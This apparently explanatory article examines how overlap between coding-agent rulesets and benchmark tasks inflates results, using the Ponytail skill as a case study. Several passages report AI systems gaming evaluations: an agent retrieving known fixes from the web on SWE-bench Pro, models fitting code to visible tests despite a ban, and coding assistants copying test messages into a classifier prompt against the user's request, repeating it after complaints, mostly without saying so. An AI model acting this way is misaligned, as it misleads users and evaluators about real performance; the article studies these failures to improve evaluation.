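# Overlap between benchmark tasks and prompt instructions in evaluating AI coding behaviour

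## What a benchmark of coding instructions is meant to show

Prompt overlap is content shared between an AI coding agent's standing instructions and the benchmark tasks used to test those instructions. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop to carry out a request. Many developers give these agents standing instructions, such as to write the least code that works. They then run a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to see whether the instructions change what the agent does. If the instructions contain an example that is also one of the tasks, a good score on that task may show only that the agent repeated the example.

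### How instructions reach the agent

A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so a program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a closing message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. By then the agent has usually changed files on the user's machine, and those changes are its main output.

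The first prompt ends with the user's request. Bolin lists the parts that come before it: general instructions for the model, tool definitions, a description of the agent's permissions, any instructions the user has set up, and a note on the working directory. The software news site InfoQ (2026) includes among these inputs AGENTS.md, a file in which a project's developers write down conventions for agents. Each later prompt in the conversation begins with the whole previous prompt, at least until the harness has to condense a long conversation. The standing instructions are therefore part of the model's input at every step.

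A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that the harness loads into the agent's prompt. The format comes from Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). Each skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description. At startup the harness puts only each installed skill's name and description into the prompt. The agent reads the rest of SKILL.md if the model judges the skill relevant to the request, and opens other files in the folder as needed. An installed skill may therefore contribute one line of instructions to a run or several hundred. Here, "ruleset" means the instruction text that reaches the model in a run, not the project's README or advertising.

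### Why people write instructions against over-building

Over-building means writing more code, features or dependencies than the request needs. InfoQ's *Ponytail Agent Skill Corrects Its Own Benchmark After Contributor Challenge* (2026) calls it a complaint that nearly every user of coding agents shares, and Scott Logic (2026), a software consultancy, describes it as frequently observed. Neither gives a count, so these are practitioners' impressions. Over-building is still worth reducing, because extra code costs money to generate and somebody has to review and maintain it. Ponytail, an open-source skill from June 2026, is one attempt to reduce it.

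According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the built-in prompt of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to tell the model to write no comments by default and no planning documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic knew that the rule was wrong for some requests but kept it because older models wrote many incorrect comments without it. The company has since deleted more than 80% of that prompt for its newest models and reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. An instruction that helps one model may not help the next, so a benchmark result applies to a particular ruleset used with a particular model.

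### The two-arm test

The usual test runs the same agent on the same tasks in two arms. An arm is one condition of an experiment, here "agent with the ruleset" and "agent without it". For each task the tester takes some measurement in both arms and subtracts, then averages over the n tasks:

D = (1/n) × Σ (result with the ruleset − result without it)

The measurement may be lines of code, cost, running time, or the share of automatic tests that the finished code passes. Every task appears in both arms, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out in D.

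JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, ran a test of this kind on 80 pairs of runs with Ponytail. The project had advertised 54% less code, but JetBrains measured 15% less, along with 10.3% lower cost and 11% less time. It found no difference in quality, but noted that 80 pairs can rule out only large differences. The same design works for skills that add knowledge. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, ran 87 tasks with and without skills on 18 combinations of model and harness, using a fresh copy of the working environment for each run. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them.

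General coding instructions often barely change the pass rate. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that instruction files in repositories made agents take more steps and spend more money, with no statistically significant change in task success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) covers only three Python repositories and finds no gain in correctness, though it cannot rule out a gain below roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. One of the methods it tested for supplying context did reduce the number of wasted test runs. Recording only passes and failures would miss effects like these, so tests of instructions against over-building also measure lines of code, cost and time.

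D measures the effect of the ruleset only if nothing else differs between the arms, and many other things can. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite leaderboard results in which one model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 58.0% and 79.8% of the same terminal tasks depending on the harness. That spread is larger than the average gain from skills in SkillsBench, so an accidental change of harness between arms could outweigh the ruleset's effect. The ruleset must also be completely absent from the arm meant to exclude it. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, audited SkillsBench's source code. In the records they examined from one harness, four of six supposedly skill-free prompts listed 48 skills that ship with the harness.

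Scores also vary by chance because an agent given the same request twice may write different code. On one SkillsBench task, about data on Martian clouds, Zhang and Long found an apparent gain of 38.1 points in an earlier batch of runs and an apparent loss of 28.2 points in a later one, although the skill files were identical. The two batches used different agents, which may explain part of the reversal. But each agent had at most three runs per arm, so one unlucky run moves the score by 33 points.

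### From the tested tasks to the next request

Someone who reads that a ruleset produces "15% less code" on a benchmark wants to know how it will affect next week's requests, which nobody has written yet. The benchmark supports a prediction about those requests if the ruleset's author knew as little about the benchmark's tasks as about the requests. A held-out task is one that played no part in writing or tuning the instructions under test.

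Suppose an author tries ten wordings of a rule on twenty tasks and keeps the one with the best score. Part of that score is luck, and part comes from phrases that happen to suit those twenty tasks. Neither part will carry over to a new task. Rerunning the same twenty tasks will remove some of the luck, but it won't remove the advantage from those phrases.

Zhang and Long measured how much luck can distort a result. They replayed old logs under a rule that loads a skill only where the agent had scored badly without one, and the rule seemed to add 2 to 3 points. They then shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill", which removed any real effect of skills from the data, and the rule still seemed to add 4 to 7 points. This happened because the same unlucky run that triggered the rule also made the run with a skill look better by comparison. On held-out runs, which had played no part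 in the decision, they found no statistically significant improvement.

To show how an instruction will affect ordinary coding work, a benchmark needs held-out tasks that also resemble that work. JetBrains found that the Ponytail skill cut code only on tasks that left room to over-build. A benchmark of only such tasks would overstate the saving for a developer with an ordinary mix of requests, even if the skill's author had never seen the tasks.

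Li and colleagues' rules for SkillsBench keep skills separate from the benchmark's tasks. Contributors had to draw their skills from public repositories or their own earlier experience, independently of the benchmark, and each skill had to serve a class of problems. The task text never names the skill to use. Li and colleagues write that without these constraints, a skill becomes "a hidden answer key". *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a later benchmark, also requires each skill to serve a class of problems, and it keeps reference solutions and checking code away from the agent.

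### How an answer can reach the agent early

An agent can get the answer to a task from its model's training data, the test environment, or its prompt, and each source requires a different remedy.

Training contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in the data a model was trained on. The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI built in 2024 from 500 real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects, each with its human-written fix. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the set, partly because many tests rejected correct solutions and partly because of contamination. It had used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the human fix or specific wording from the task description for some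 tasks.

The announcement gives examples of recall but no rate. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) reports numbers for ten earlier models. Liang and colleagues gave each model the text of a bug report and the project's name, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model named the right file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, while no model exceeded 53% on equally popular projects outside the benchmark. To account for the models' possible familiarity with the benchmark's 12 projects, they also tested newer bug reports from those projects. Accuracy was 50% to 68% on these, compared with 60% to 76% on the benchmark. This drop is smaller than the one on outside projects, so familiarity with the projects probably explains much of the gap and recall of particular tasks the rest.

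A model can find answers in the test environment even if it never saw them in training. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information that the evaluator did not intend to provide and that would not be available in the real situation. For example, an agent with internet access can look up the public fix for a bug from 2019. CAISI reviewed its own logs in late 2025 and found this to be rare on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's o3 had solved 2 of 498 tasks by reading a later version of the code.

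Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post for the code-editor company Cursor, reports far more copying of known fixes with a newer model. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, 63% of the successful runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web and sometimes from the repository's own later history. A model classified the runs, so the 63% is an estimate. When Cursor removed that history and blocked nearly all network access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The runs that retrieved the fix account for about 55 of the original 87 points, but sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14. The agent could apparently have solved most of those tasks without copying, so finding that an answer was available does not show how much of the score depended on it.

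The prompt is the remaining route. Zhang and Long's audit found three SkillsBench tasks in which the skill contained scoring requirements or definitions that the task description left out. One task asks for a distance connected with an earthquake, and its automatic checker accepts only answers within 0.01 km of a reference value. The skill names the map projection that produces this value, but the task description doesn't mention a projection. When Zhang and Long gave the checker distances computed by three different methods, only the one based on that projection passed. Across the three tasks, the skills raised the average score by 74.6 points, compared with 18.7 points over the whole benchmark. The skills also gave broader guidance, so the missing requirements may not account for all of the rise. Zhang and Long do not allege that the overlap was intentional. Another of the three skills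 told the agent to recalculate a spreadsheet before saving it, which is sound practice and was also necessary to pass the checker.

*SkillRevise* (2026), which describes a method for improving skills from records of agents' runs, checks the revised skills for task answers and treats this problem as distinct from training contamination. The usual remedies for training contamination do not solve it. Fresh tasks work against training contamination because a model cannot have learned a task that was written after its training ended. But a ruleset can be edited after the task is written, so a new task helps only if the ruleset's author did not draw on it. Sealing the environment does not help either. The tester can cut off web access and delete the repository's history, but the ruleset has to stay in the prompt because it is what the benchmark is testing.

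The two-arm design also protects less against an answer in the ruleset than against other leaks. Both arms use the same model and environment, so a memorised fix or an open web connection helps both, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of the advantage. Some of it can remain. Jain notes that agents tried to look up answers more often when their instructions told them to keep working without stopping, so a ruleset can change how often an agent uses a leak. But an answer in the ruleset is present in only one arm, so whatever it adds to the score becomes part of D and cannot be distinguished from a general effect of the instructions.

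An author can create overlap between a ruleset's examples and its benchmark by following ordinary advice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends examples that "mirror your actual use case closely" and vary enough to keep the model from picking up unintended patterns. This is sensible for daily work, but if the author then tests the ruleset on the same use case, the benchmark tasks will tend to resemble the examples, and some may be the same.

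## How an example in the prompt can supply the answer to a task

Suppose a ruleset tells an agent to use ready-made tools where they exist, and gives one example. If a user asks it to count how often each word occurs in a text, the agent should call `Counter`, a counting tool in Python's standard library, instead of writing its own counting class. One of the benchmark's tasks also requires counting how often each word occurs in a text.

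The harness puts the ruleset before the request, so the example comes before the task in the prompt. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything earlier in the prompt affects which token it picks next. The task matches the first half of the example, which is followed by `Counter`, so the model is very likely to continue with `Counter` too. The agent submits 2 lines of code, compared with 30 without the ruleset, and the benchmark records a 93% reduction.

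An agent that had applied the general rule would have submitted the same 2 lines as one that repeated the example, so the saving doesn't show which happened. An agent that applies the rule should also look for ready-made tools when it has to parse a date or read a settings file. An agent that only repeats the example will use `Counter` to count words and may over-build everything else. Ponytail's date-picker example raises the same doubt.

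### Evidence that models copy from the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from the instructions and examples in its prompt, without further training. An early explanation centred on induction heads, a type of attention head. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "vintage cars" appears in a text and "vintage" turns up again, the head makes "cars" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) linked these heads to in-context learning, partly by comparing very small models. Two-layer models, in which induction heads can form, gain much more from context than one-layer models, which have simpler copying heads.

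Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested the idea on larger models by disabling heads. To find the induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of tokens repeated four times and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had come next in an earlier repeat. They then disabled the top 1% or 3% of heads and, for comparison, the same number of random heads from the same layers. In one task, Llama-3-8B had to label four-letter sequences according to whether they repeated a pair of letters, as in X H X H. With ten labelled examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Disabling the top 1% of heads, about ten, lowered accuracy to 59.7%, while disabling random heads lowered it only to 85.9%.

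The heads that repeat exact sequences also help a model use an example that only resembles the query. In another task, the model labelled pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal, and Crosbie and Shutova excluded examples that shared a word with the query in the same role. Disabling the top 3% of heads still cut accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%, while disabling random heads cut it only to 98.3%. These were short labelling tasks, so the results do not show how much an agent's code-writing depends on the same heads.

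Experiments on model outputs show how strongly a matching example can influence an answer. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) asked two models to label reviews as positive or negative when the prompt already contained the same review as a labelled example. The models gave the example's label 90.8% and 94.2% of the time when it was correct, and 73.9% and 81.7% of the time when it was wrong. The wrong labels are the better test of copying because a model may arrive at a correct label without the example.

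Earlier the same year, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) had reported that replacing the labels in the examples with random ones barely lowered accuracy, which seems to contradict this. The result suggested that models take from examples mainly the format, the range of possible labels and the kind of text to expect. Lyu and colleagues found that both results hold, depending on how similar the examples are to the review under test. Incorrect labels made little difference when the examples were chosen at random, but lowered accuracy a lot when the examples were the most similar ones. Models tend to take the answer itself from an example that closely resembles the task, whereas they learn mostly the form of an answer from a less similar one.

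In programming, an example that solves the same task can help a model far more than one that solves a similar task. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 362 exercises from LeetCode, a site for practising programming-contest problems. Qwen2.5-32B solved 55.3% of them in Python with no example in the prompt and 98.6% when the prompt contained the exercise's own solution. With solutions to five similar exercises it solved between 52% and 57%, depending on the measure of similarity, and with solutions to five random ones it solved 53.6%. The code the model wrote after seeing similar solutions was not measurably closer to them than the code it wrote without them.

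Including an exercise's own solution in the prompt did not guarantee success. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite rose only from 30.9% to 63.5% with it. The solution still helped when Li, Chen and colleagues replaced all its function and variable names with labels such as `var0`. With this change, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86.5% to 55.5%, still well above the 38.4% it reached with no example. The larger Qwen model kept most of the benefit, at 89.2%.

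In all these cases, copying the example and understanding it would usually produce the same correct answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which they produce different ones. The prompt defines endings for made-up words: "small" adds *-il*, "big" adds *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. It then shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for the missing one, "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*. Copying the ending of the closest example gives *wug-or-um*. If the model assigns probability p_c to the copied answer and p_r to the answer that follows the rule, its tendency to copy is

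P(copy) = p_c / (p_c + p_r)

Of 17 models, six scored at least 0.70 on this measure, eight scored at most 0.30 and three fell in between. Size did not determine the result, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied while a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed the rule. Yang and colleagues also hid individual parts of the prompt from the models. In the copying Pythia models, hiding the ending in the closest example changed the balance between the two answers about twice as much as hiding the word "many" in the question. In the rule-following models, hiding "many" had several times the effect of hiding the ending.

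The Pythia models did take the question into account. When the experimenters altered the models' internal record of the requested word, the models switched to the matching combination if the prompt had shown it, but rarely built one that the prompt had not shown. On a benchmark whose tasks all appear in the prompt, such a model could score as well as one that follows the rule. These were small open models, and the ones that power current coding agents may well follow rules more reliably, but the benchmark would not show whether they do.

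Evidence closer to everyday use comes from agents that store records of finished tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for a new task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, which answered questions about health records, planned driving routes and classified network attacks. The more closely the retrieved tasks resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This is a correlation between running averages that both changed as the memory grew, so it is weaker evidence than Lyu and colleagues' results with wrong labels. The effect of stored mistakes supports the same conclusion. The health-records agent answered 38.9% of questions correctly when it stored only its correct work, 13.0% when it stored everything, and 16.9% when it used a fixed set of 100 records.

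Adding a line to the ruleset that tells the agent not to reuse an example is unlikely to prevent reuse reliably. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) varied whether five models could see a task's tests and whether the prompt restricted the use of those tests. They describe visible tests as strong signals that a model can exploit despite an explicit ban. The most common adaptation they found was refining the code to fit the tests.

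### Four degrees of overlap

The effect of an example depends so much on how similar it is to the task that "the prompt overlaps with the benchmark" is too coarse to be useful. The tasks below show four degrees of overlap with the `Counter` example, in which the request is to count how often each word occurs in a text.

| Degree of overlap | Benchmark task | Short solution |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | Count how often each word occurs in a text. | `Counter(text.split())` |
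| Same request, reworded | Given an article, list its words with the number of appearances of each. | `Counter(article.split())` |
| Different request, same solution | Check whether two words are anagrams. | `Counter(a) == Counter(b)` |
| Same kind of situation | Find the median response time in a list. | `statistics.median(times)` |

When a task has the same wording as an example in the prompt, success shows that the agent can find the example and repeat it. Almost any capable model can do this, so a failure would be more interesting because it would suggest that the ruleset never reached the model.

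If the task rewords the example's request, the agent also has to recognise that the two requests mean the same thing. This matters to users, who won't phrase things as the ruleset does. The test still provides little evidence about the rule, because the prompt contains the complete answer and the agent only has to change the variable name.

The anagram task is harder to judge. The example has nothing to do with anagrams, so the agent must see that two words are anagrams if their letter counts match. Success shows a real but narrow skill, recognising where a particular tool fits, and the ruleset has still supplied that tool. The example may help here, even though Li, Chen and colleagues' results with similar exercises might suggest it would do little. Their models had to solve whole contest problems, and a hint about one short library call may carry over more easily.

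Of the four tasks, only finding the median response time tests the general instruction. It requires `statistics.median`, which the ruleset doesn't mention. As in the ruleset's example, the standard library already contains what the user wants, but an agent might write its own version anyway. If the agent calls `statistics.median` more often with the ruleset than without it, the rule has affected a case whose answer the author did not supply.

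A benchmark of over-building needs tasks that present the same kind of situation as the prompt. JetBrains saw Ponytail cut code only on tasks that left room to over-build, so other tasks, such as correcting a wrong sign in a formula, would mostly show no effect. This overlap does not invalidate a result, but it limits the result to requests of that kind. Li and colleagues' rules for SkillsBench distinguish such overlap from supplying the answer. A skill may not contain a task's filenames, constants or expected outputs, or the exact sequence of commands that solves it, and an automated check rejects submissions that appear to break this rule. But a skill must apply to a class of tasks, so overlap in the kind of situation is intended. *SkillRevise* draws a similar line for repairs to existing code. An agent may use the names of files and tests while working on a repair, but a skill that keeps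 the recipe for that repair afterwards counts as leaked.

An example that contains no answer can still influence how an agent works. The blog post *I Put One Example in a Prompt* describes a test in which an agent could read a code repository only by fetching web addresses. To explain that an address ending in a slash returns a list of files, the author gave the address of the source-code folder as an example. Over ten runs, the agent made 70 requests, all for folder listings or code files, and never opened the documentation. When the same agent had ordinary file tools, it looked for the documentation immediately. The two set-ups differed in their tools as well as in the example, and the author does not present this as a controlled study. The agent's answers were correct every time, and the author discovered the pattern only because the server kept a log.

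### How a few overlapping tasks move the average

Let p be the share of benchmark tasks that overlap with the ruleset's examples. Let E_o be the average effect on those tasks and E_r the average effect on the rest. The benchmark's overall average is then

D = p × E_o + (1 − p) × E_r

This is the ordinary average over all tasks, split into two groups. In an invented benchmark of 12 tasks, the ruleset contains examples for 2. It cuts the code on those 2 tasks by 92% and on each of the other 10 by 10%:

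D = (2/12) × 92% + (10/12) × 10% = 15.3% + 8.3% = 23.7%

The announcement would read "24% less code", which is the average, although no task came out near 24%. The median, the middle value when the 12 results are put in order, is 10%. A reader who sees both figures can at least tell that a few tasks are raising the average. But the median can mislead too, because it would jump to 92% if 7 of the 12 tasks overlapped with the prompt.

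Adding new tasks dilutes the overlap. With the same 2 overlapping tasks among 120, the average would be 11.4%.

Subtracting E_r from both sides of the formula shows how far the overlap pulls the average away from the effect on the other tasks:

D − E_r = p × (E_o − E_r)

In the invented case, the distortion is one sixth of 82 points, or 13.7 points. The distortion is small if few tasks overlap, and it disappears if the ruleset affects both groups equally. A shared example is therefore a reason to look at the two groups separately, but it doesn't by itself prove that the headline result is wrong.

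Many benchmarks calculate the saving from total lines of code instead of averaging the tasks' percentages. In that case, p must be the overlapping tasks' share of the lines written without the ruleset. Suppose the agent without the ruleset writes 200 lines for each of the 2 overlapping tasks and 50 for each of the other 10. The overlapping tasks then account for 400 of 900 lines, and the saving is 46.4%, even though the percentage saved on each task is the same as before. Over-building makes such a large share likely, because tasks on which agents write far too much code have high line counts without the ruleset.

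Splitting the tasks into two groups does not show why the groups differ. A prompt's author tends to illustrate a rule with a striking case of over-building, and such a case leaves more code to cut whether or not it appears in the prompt as an example. Some of the 92% might remain if the author deleted the example and kept the rule. Rerunning the test with that change, a form of ablation, would show how much.

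### How the overlap arises

A ruleset and a benchmark can share a task without anyone copying a file. For example, a developer might watch an agent install a library to do something the language can already do. The episode is annoying and memorable, so the developer sensibly uses it as the example in a new rule, and later as the first test of whether the rule works.

Tuning a prompt against a benchmark creates this overlap more directly. Someone runs the benchmark, sees which tasks fail and adds instructions or examples to deal with them. A blog post, *The Eval Set Your Prompt Engineers Turned Into Production Few-Shots*, illustrates this with a story about two teams that share a code repository. One team collects difficult cases and agrees on ideal answers to test a product. The other needs good examples for the product's prompt and takes them from that collection. The test scores climb for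 months while answers to unfamiliar questions get slightly worse. The story has no data, but its account of the motive is convincing: the cases a model used to fail are the best teaching material available, and adding them to the prompt raises the score more than adding cases it already passed.

Software can also select examples by searching a collection for text related to the request and adding it to the prompt, as many systems do. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,427 tasks in which a model had to complete a function in a real code project. They excluded the function's own code from the search, but not the project's tests. Their three better search methods added between 52% and 67% of the relevant unit tests, which are small programs that check a function's output, to the prompt, compared with 2.4% for a simple keyword search. In one case, the model left out a fixed prefix that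 the function's output required until the prompt included a test that showed it.

One experiment used tasks with at least two unit tests, keeping one test hidden and adding another to the keyword results, along with the names of the functions and variables used in the true solution. With this added material, Qwen2.5-32B's success rate rose from 22.2% to 28.7%. This is not necessarily cheating, since a developer working in that project could often have read the same tests, but it does change what the benchmark measures.

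Systems that improve skills automatically run a similar risk, because they revise a skill after examining an agent's attempts at benchmark tasks. SkillRevise required every retained skill to turn task-specific details into general steps, and a manual check found no direct answers in the final versions. SkillRevise acknowledges that the check could not cover every intermediate draft, and that feedback from the scoring program may still push a skill towards whatever that program can observe. A skill that contains no answers may therefore still fit the scoring program better than it fits the work.

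An AI assistant can create the overlap even when the user has asked for the opposite. A developer was improving a small spam classifier, a prompt containing a few labelled messages. Some test messages kept failing, so the developer asked a coding assistant for more examples, unlike the existing ones. The classifier passed many more tests on the next run. The developer then read the new examples and found that the assistant had copied the failing test messages into the prompt. When the developer complained, the assistant did it again in a less obvious way. It wrote new examples only after several more complaints.

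The developer then tested this with four models, running each 20 times. He or she gave each model the classifier's prompt and the whole test set, and asked for about ten more varied examples. Qwen3-coder put test messages into the prompt in 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11, counting two near-copies. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Gemini's replies mentioned the copying in 2 of its 11 cases, and Qwen3-coder's in none. The developer then pointed out that some examples looked identical to test cases and asked for new ones. Qwen3-coder still copied in 4 of its 15 cases and Gemini in 1 of its 11.

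The experiment was small and did not include newer models. Zero copies in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The experiment also made copying easy by placing the test set in the request, although people who ask for help with a failing prompt often do the same. Claude Sonnet 5's examples were not copies, since they repeated no test message, but they often followed the same templates. A classifier with those examples in its prompt would therefore have scored higher on the test than on real mail.

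### When users receive the example too

A ruleset's developer can make a good case for keeping the task in the benchmark. Everyone who installs the ruleset gets the example with it, so when a user asks for a word count, the agent will write 2 lines instead of 30. Leaving the task out would hide a benefit that users receive.

The reply is correct as far as it goes, and the averaging formula shows how far that is. If q is the share of a user's own requests that overlap with the examples, the user can expect an average saving of

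q × E_o + (1 − q) × E_r

The benchmark's average is right for this user if q equals p. In the invented benchmark p is one sixth, so a developer who asks for word counts one time in six will save 23.7%, and the overlap does no harm for that person. If only one request in a hundred resembles the examples, the saving is 10.8%. The dispute is about how often the benefit occurs, not whether it is real, and a benchmark written by the ruleset's author provides no information about that frequency. The calculation also assumes that E_o stays the same in ordinary use, which is doubtful if the benchmark repeated the example word for word and users don't.

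The whole purpose of some texts is to supply the answers. Version 16 of Next.js, a website framework maintained by the company Vercel, introduced functions that were missing from the training data of the models then in use, so agents wrote outdated code. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes tests of several ways to give agents the current documentation. Vercel deliberately aimed the tasks at the new functions, so an agent that had never read about them could hardly succeed without consulting the documentation.

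Without documentation, the agent passed 53% of the tasks. With the documentation installed as a skill, it also passed 53%, because in 56% of cases it never opened the skill. An explicit instruction to use the skill raised the rate to 79%. The agent passed 100% when AGENTS.md contained an index of the documentation files and an instruction to prefer looking things up over relying on training. The index was 8 kilobytes and contained only the locations of the files, which the agent could open as needed.

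The gap between 53% and 79% concerns access to the text, not its quality. *SkillBuffBench* separates the two by running each task in three arms: without skills, with skills a person picked as relevant, and with a whole library from which the harness selects. The difference between the first two arms is an upper limit on what the skills' content can contribute. The difference between the last two is the loss when the agent fails to find the right skill. A test with only one skill arm can't distinguish a useless text from one the agent never opened.

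Vercel also found that the agent could follow the documentation too closely. When told that it must use the skill, the agent wrote one page of a website correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's configuration file. With the same documentation, it got both right when told to explore the project first and then consult the skill. Vercel's explanation is that an agent that reads the documentation first anchors on its patterns and misses the project's context.

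Vercel's tests measure whether the text helps on these tasks, which is reasonable for documentation. Anyone who builds a site with Next.js 16 will need some of the same functions, so a user's requests should resemble the tasks far more than a random developer's requests resemble a word count. Users also receive the material. Next.js (2026) cited the 100% result when it announced that new projects would contain an AGENTS.md file by default. Since version 16.3, Next.js adds a short paragraph to that file when it detects a coding agent, unless the user opts out. The paragraph tells the agent to read the relevant guide before writing code. Vercel tested an index instead, so the 100% result does not strictly apply to this paragraph.

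Even here, explaining a function is different from giving away the test. Documentation can reasonably explain how to cache a page. But if it contained the exact page that the task asks for, the agent could pass by copying it, and the result would no longer show that the explanation was usable. Vercel says it removed "test leakage" from an earlier version of its tasks, but gives no details.

Vercel's tests were not designed to show whether the text in AGENTS.md changes an agent's behaviour in general. An agent that looks up Next.js functions because AGENTS.md lists the files may still guess at functions in every other framework. To find out whether the instruction to prefer looking things up made the agent more careful, Vercel would have had to test the agent on a library that its index does not cover.

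The benefit of a text that supplies answers also depends on what the model doesn't already know. On the scoreboard that Next.js publishes, 5 of the 16 current agents in late 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, passed every task without the documentation. Newer training data may cover the functions, or the agents may find the documentation by themselves. Kimi K2.7 Code improved from 75% to 93% with the documentation. The scoring is lenient, since a task counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds. A note also describes the second column as showing additional tasks passed with the documentation. If Next.js simply adds those to the first column, the table cannot show whether the documentation made the result worse on any task.

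An evaluation of a ruleset against over-building has to measure the ruleset's effect on behaviour in general. Documentation can cover most of what a framework offers, so its author can fairly claim to have anticipated the user's next request, but nobody can list every request that an agent might over-build. Anyone who writes an instruction to use the least code that works is therefore promising an effect on requests that no example covers, which is written as E_r in the formula.

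## A case in full: the Ponytail skill and its benchmarks

Ponytail, a skill Dietrich Gebert released on 12 June 2026, comes with a promise of this kind. By October the project had published several benchmarks, with reported reductions in code of 53% to 94%. The ruleset gives the browser's built-in date field as an example of a short solution, and the benchmark behind the best-known figure, 54%, includes a request for a date picker. This overlap probably accounts for less of the published savings than two other problems: a baseline that wrote several answers to each question, and a choice of tasks that invite over-building.

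### What the ruleset tells the agent

Claude Code Marketplaces' *Ponytail*, an entry in a directory of plugins, reproduces the ruleset as it stood around version 4.8. It tells the model to act as a lazy senior developer, where lazy "means efficient, not careless". Before writing code, the agent has to work through seven steps and stop at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Does this need to exist at all?
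2. Does the codebase already contain it?
3. Does the standard library do it?
4. Does the platform, such as the browser or the database, have a feature that covers it?
5. Does a dependency that the project has already installed solve it?
6. Can it be one line?
7. Only then, write the minimum that works.

The fourth step includes the example of preferring `<input type="date">` "over a picker lib". This single HTML element makes the browser show its own calendar, so the developer needs neither a library nor a hand-built component. The example contains a likely request, the over-built solution and the short one. It was already in an earlier version of Ponytail's text, which lacked the question about the codebase.

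The answer in the example is meant to change with the form's requirements. *A deep dive into Ponytail* describes a form that needs a calendar system the browser's date field can't represent. In that case the fourth step fails, and the agent should go on to the fifth.

In a longer example, the user asks for a cache, which stores API responses so that the program doesn't have to fetch them again. The ruleset gives a suitable reply for each of Ponytail's three strengths. At the default strength, the agent adds `@lru_cache(maxsize=1000)`, a ready-made cache from Python's standard library, and mentions that it skipped a custom class. At the weakest, it builds the cache and points out the one-line alternative. At the strongest, it adds no cache until measurements show a need for one.

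The ruleset also lists things the agent must not cut: checks on input from untrusted sources, error handling that prevents data loss, security measures, basic accessibility and anything the user explicitly requested. The agent must read the code that a change touches before it picks a solution, and it must leave one small test for any logic that could break, so the ruleset can add code on a tiny task. *Controlled benchmark · Claude Opus 4.8* compared the agent with and without the skill on 12 build tasks and found that it wrote roughly half as much code with the skill. The exception was a trivial health check for a server, where the test requirement produced a second test file.

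### Five short tasks and a talkative baseline

The project's first widely quoted figure was 80% to 94% less code. It came from a benchmark in which the model received one prompt and gave one reply, without editing any files, and a script counted the lines of code in the reply. According to Ponytail's June README, the benchmark had five tasks, three models and ten runs per task, and reported medians. It compared Ponytail with no skill and with Caveman, a skill that makes the model answer in clipped prose.

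Scott Logic prints the five requests, which are for a Python function that validates email addresses, a delay on a search box so that it doesn't call the server at every keystroke, a script that adds up a column in a data file, a countdown timer for a web page, and a limit on how often users can call a server. None is for a date picker or a cache, the ruleset's two examples, so the 80% to 94% can't have come from either example.

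Colin Eberhardt, Scott Logic's chief technology officer, reran the tests on Anthropic's Haiku model and found a different cause. Without instructions, the model often offered several alternative solutions, and the script counted the lines in all of them. A real coding agent works under a general prompt that makes it write code into files, so it has little reason to pad its answer in this way. Eberhardt added short instructions to the baseline, one at a time:

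| Prompt | Average lines of code |
|---|---|
| No instructions | 108 |
| One example only, no commentary | 16 |
| One example only, "Follow YAGNI principles" | 10.4 |
| Ponytail | 8.25 |
| One example only, YAGNI and one-liners | 6.9 |

YAGNI stands for "You Ain't Gonna Need It", a programming principle from the 1990s against building things before anyone needs them. Eberhardt considers the Ponytail ruleset little more than a description of this principle.

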